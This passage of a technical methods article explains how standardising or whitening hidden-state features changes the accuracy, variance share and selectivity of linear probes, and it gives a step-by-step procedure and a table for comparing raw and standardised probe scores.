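| DINOv3 small | 0.86 | 25.7% | 0.45 | 2.3% |
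| DINOv3 base | 0.91 | 18.8% | 0.66 | 2.3% |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 | 16.9% | 0.74 | 2.4% |

Better decoding doesn't show that a property has become more prominent. From the smallest trained network to the largest, decoding improved from 0.855 to 0.914 while the positions' share of the variance fell by a third. Among the untrained networks, decoding improved much more, while the share barely changed. Larger networks have more features, and Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover a wide range of properties of the input from enough random features.

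Normalising can change the share without any change in the network. If the feature holding the property in the 768-feature example had a standard deviation of 0.01, standardising would raise its share from about one part in 7.7 million to one part in 768. In DINOv3 base, standardising each feature changed the share only slightly, from 18.1% to 17.5%, in a run with slightly different settings.

Whitening mattered much more. When Kutluozen and colleagues whitened only the 12 directions with the most variance, the positions accounted for 26% of the variance. When they whitened all 768, the figure fell to 0.9%, because whitening gives each direction a variance of 1, however little it had before. Even if hidden states consisted of three properties and a little noise, the properties' share of the variance would be above 95% with the top three directions whitened and below 30% with the top 64. Researchers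 who want to know how prominent a property is in the network should therefore calculate its share from the raw hidden states.

The share doesn't measure learning or importance either. On simple pictures of single shapes, the untrained DINOv3 base had a share of 61% and the trained one 9%. An untrained network can have a high share because its output stays close to the pixels, and a few simple properties account for much of the variation in such pictures. A property that the network has learned perfectly can also have a small share, as Lampinen and colleagues' experiments showed. These results come from image networks, and the shares could be quite different for grammatical properties in language models.

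### Why selectivity has to be measured again

Standardising makes small features easier for a probe to use with any labels, including arbitrary ones. A probe that becomes more accurate on part of speech may also have become better at memorising words, so a selectivity score from a probe trained on the raw features no longer applies.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common words, each with a random label of +1 or −1 and a hidden state that is the same in every sentence. The hidden states have 768 uncorrelated features, with standard deviations spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. The ridge penalty is 0.01 per example. Ridge regression keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of each feature's weight, where s is the feature's standard deviation and λ is the penalty. These fractions add up to the probe's effective number of free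 weights, which is 384 on raw features and 760 on standardised ones. Standardising raises accuracy on the random labels from about 84% to 97%, so selectivity falls unless accuracy on the real property rises by at least 13 points.

Standardising could also increase selectivity. If word identity lies mainly in large features and the property in small ones, standardising improves accuracy on the real labels more than on the random ones. In Houghton and colleagues' Pythia models, it also reduced the overlap between the directions for word identity and part of speech, which might make memorising words less useful to a probe. Finding out which effect is larger requires a new control task on the standardised features.

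Li and Subramani measured selectivity more broadly than other recent work, although they used raw features. For both inflection and lexemes, linear probes were more selective on average than small neural networks. In Turkish, however, the neural networks were more selective for several model families. On lexemes, the neural networks were slightly more accurate but less selective, which suggests that some of their extra accuracy came from memorisation.

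Selectivity can differ greatly between layers with similar accuracy. At the start of Llama 3 8B, a linear probe identified inflection with 91.2% accuracy, but its selectivity was only 0.04. A quarter of the way through the model, accuracy was 97.1% and selectivity was 0.52. Individual words are so easy to recognise from the early hidden states that the probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones.

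Feature scale may have affected the comparison between the two types of probe. Unlike the linear probe, the neural network was trained iteratively, and it used the same learning rate for all models even though their feature scales differed greatly. Standardising the features could increase or reduce the neural network's disadvantage.

### How to compare raw and standardised probes

The following procedure separates the effect of feature scale from the other reasons why two probes might score differently.

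1. **Inspect the features in each layer.** Calculate every feature's mean and standard deviation on the same tokens that the probe will use, and check whether a few tokens, such as the first in each text, account for the largest values. Look at the variance along the main principal components too, since features can be correlated. Compare the overall size of the hidden states between layers and models.

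2. **Calculate the means and standard deviations from the training data only.** Apply the same values to the validation and test data, and do not use separate values for each text or cluster. Using the test data would give the probe information about examples it is supposed to be seeing for the first time. Drop features that are almost constant, or add a small constant to their variance, so that standardising does not amplify pure noise.

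3. **Tune both probes separately and train them until they converge.** Because a penalty falls most heavily on directions with little variance, the search for the raw probe must include much smaller penalties than the standardised probe needs. Kutluozen and colleagues searched penalties from 0.001 to 100,000 in their later experiments. For a probe trained step by step, double the number of steps and check that accuracy on validation data stays the same.

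4. **Give the baselines the same treatment.** An untrained network needs its own means, standard deviations and search for the best penalty, since its features may be much smaller and a borrowed penalty can understate its score. With a fixed penalty, Kutluozen and colleagues' probe scored 0.88 on the trained DINOv3 base and 0.33 on the untrained one. With tuned penalties, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, which cut the apparent benefit of training from 0.55 to 0.25. A control task uses the same hidden states as the real task, so it should keep the normalisation and penalty of the probe it is checking.

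5. **Report both scores.** Give the raw and standardised accuracy for every layer, with selectivity for each, the baselines, and the variation between runs. Include the chosen penalty, how it was scaled, the optimiser, the number of steps, and which tokens supplied the hidden states. Readers also need to know whether the hidden states came from before or after the model's own normalisation.

### Two protocols from 2026

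*Probing Visual Concepts* follows several of these steps. For every combination of model, visual concept, distance and layer, the researchers calculated means and standard deviations from the training images and applied them to the validation and test images. For most concepts, the training, validation and test images came from different simulated towns, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the scenery. They repeated the process ten times, including the search for a learning rate. The standard deviation between runs averaged 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

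This protocol suits comparisons between layers, but its main weakness is the small amount of training data. For a concept with two classes, the probe learned weights for 4,096 or more features in the language layers from only 800 training images. Many different sets of weights can fit so few examples, and the researchers varied the learning rate but left the optimiser's other settings, including weight decay, at their defaults. Searching over penalties as well, with both standardised and raw features, would show how much the results depend on standardising.

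In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) needed a single probe to work on many models. In one experiment, the probe had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers to serve as the models and tested the probe on classifiers it had not seen. Each classifier's hidden features have their own typical size, which the probe could use to identify the classifier instead of checking the response. The probe was a neural network, but this problem would also affect a linear one.

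Goyal and colleagues therefore standardised the hidden features within each classifier. They then standardised all the probe's inputs again, using statistics from the training classifiers, and capped values at five standard deviations from the mean. For each probe, they tried 64 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and dropout and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

The first step used all of each classifier's examples, including those of the test classifiers. This did not leak information between the training and test data, because each classifier belonged to only one of them. But it means an auditor would need a batch of examples from any new model before judging a single response.

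Standardising within each model is also safe here because every classifier supplied equal numbers of real and substituted responses. If substitutions were common in some classifiers and rare in others, subtracting each classifier's mean would remove part of the difference between real and substituted responses. In speech models, standardising within each recording hid the speaker's identity from a linear probe in the same way. A linguistic study that trains one probe on several language models could use this method, but the score would then measure a different linear function of the raw hidden states for each model.

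### Reading the two scores

The table below suggests how to interpret the four possible results, assuming the researchers measured accuracy on held-out data. A score counts as high only if it is well above what the probe would get by always choosing the most common label.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | The property is linearly decodable, and feature scale did not prevent the raw probe from finding it | Selectivity, and whether changing the hidden states changes the model's output |
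| Only the standardised score high | The property is linearly decodable, but the raw probe missed it because of its penalty, training time or limited data | Smaller penalties, more steps and more data for the raw probe |
| Both scores low | The property may be absent, encoded in a non-linear way, or too hard to learn from the available data | More training data, other layers, and a small neural network as the probe |
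| Standardised score lower | Standardising amplified noise, or reduced the influence of large features that carry the property | Stronger penalties, more data, and the effect of dropping nearly constant features |

When only the standardised score is high, the follow-up tests can identify the cause. If the probe on raw features reaches the same score with a smaller penalty or more training steps, its original settings caused the low score. If it does so only with more data, feature scale was making the property harder to learn from a limited sample. In both cases, the standardised score is the better estimate of how well a linear classifier can recover the property.

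Small differences between the scores need a statistical test. With 1,000 test words and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of a single score is about one percentage point. Comparing the two probes word by word is more precise, because only the words that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the standardised probe alone is right on 28 words and the raw probe alone on 12, the gap is 1.6 points, about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a split of 22 to 18, the gap would be 0.4 points and could easily be due to chance.
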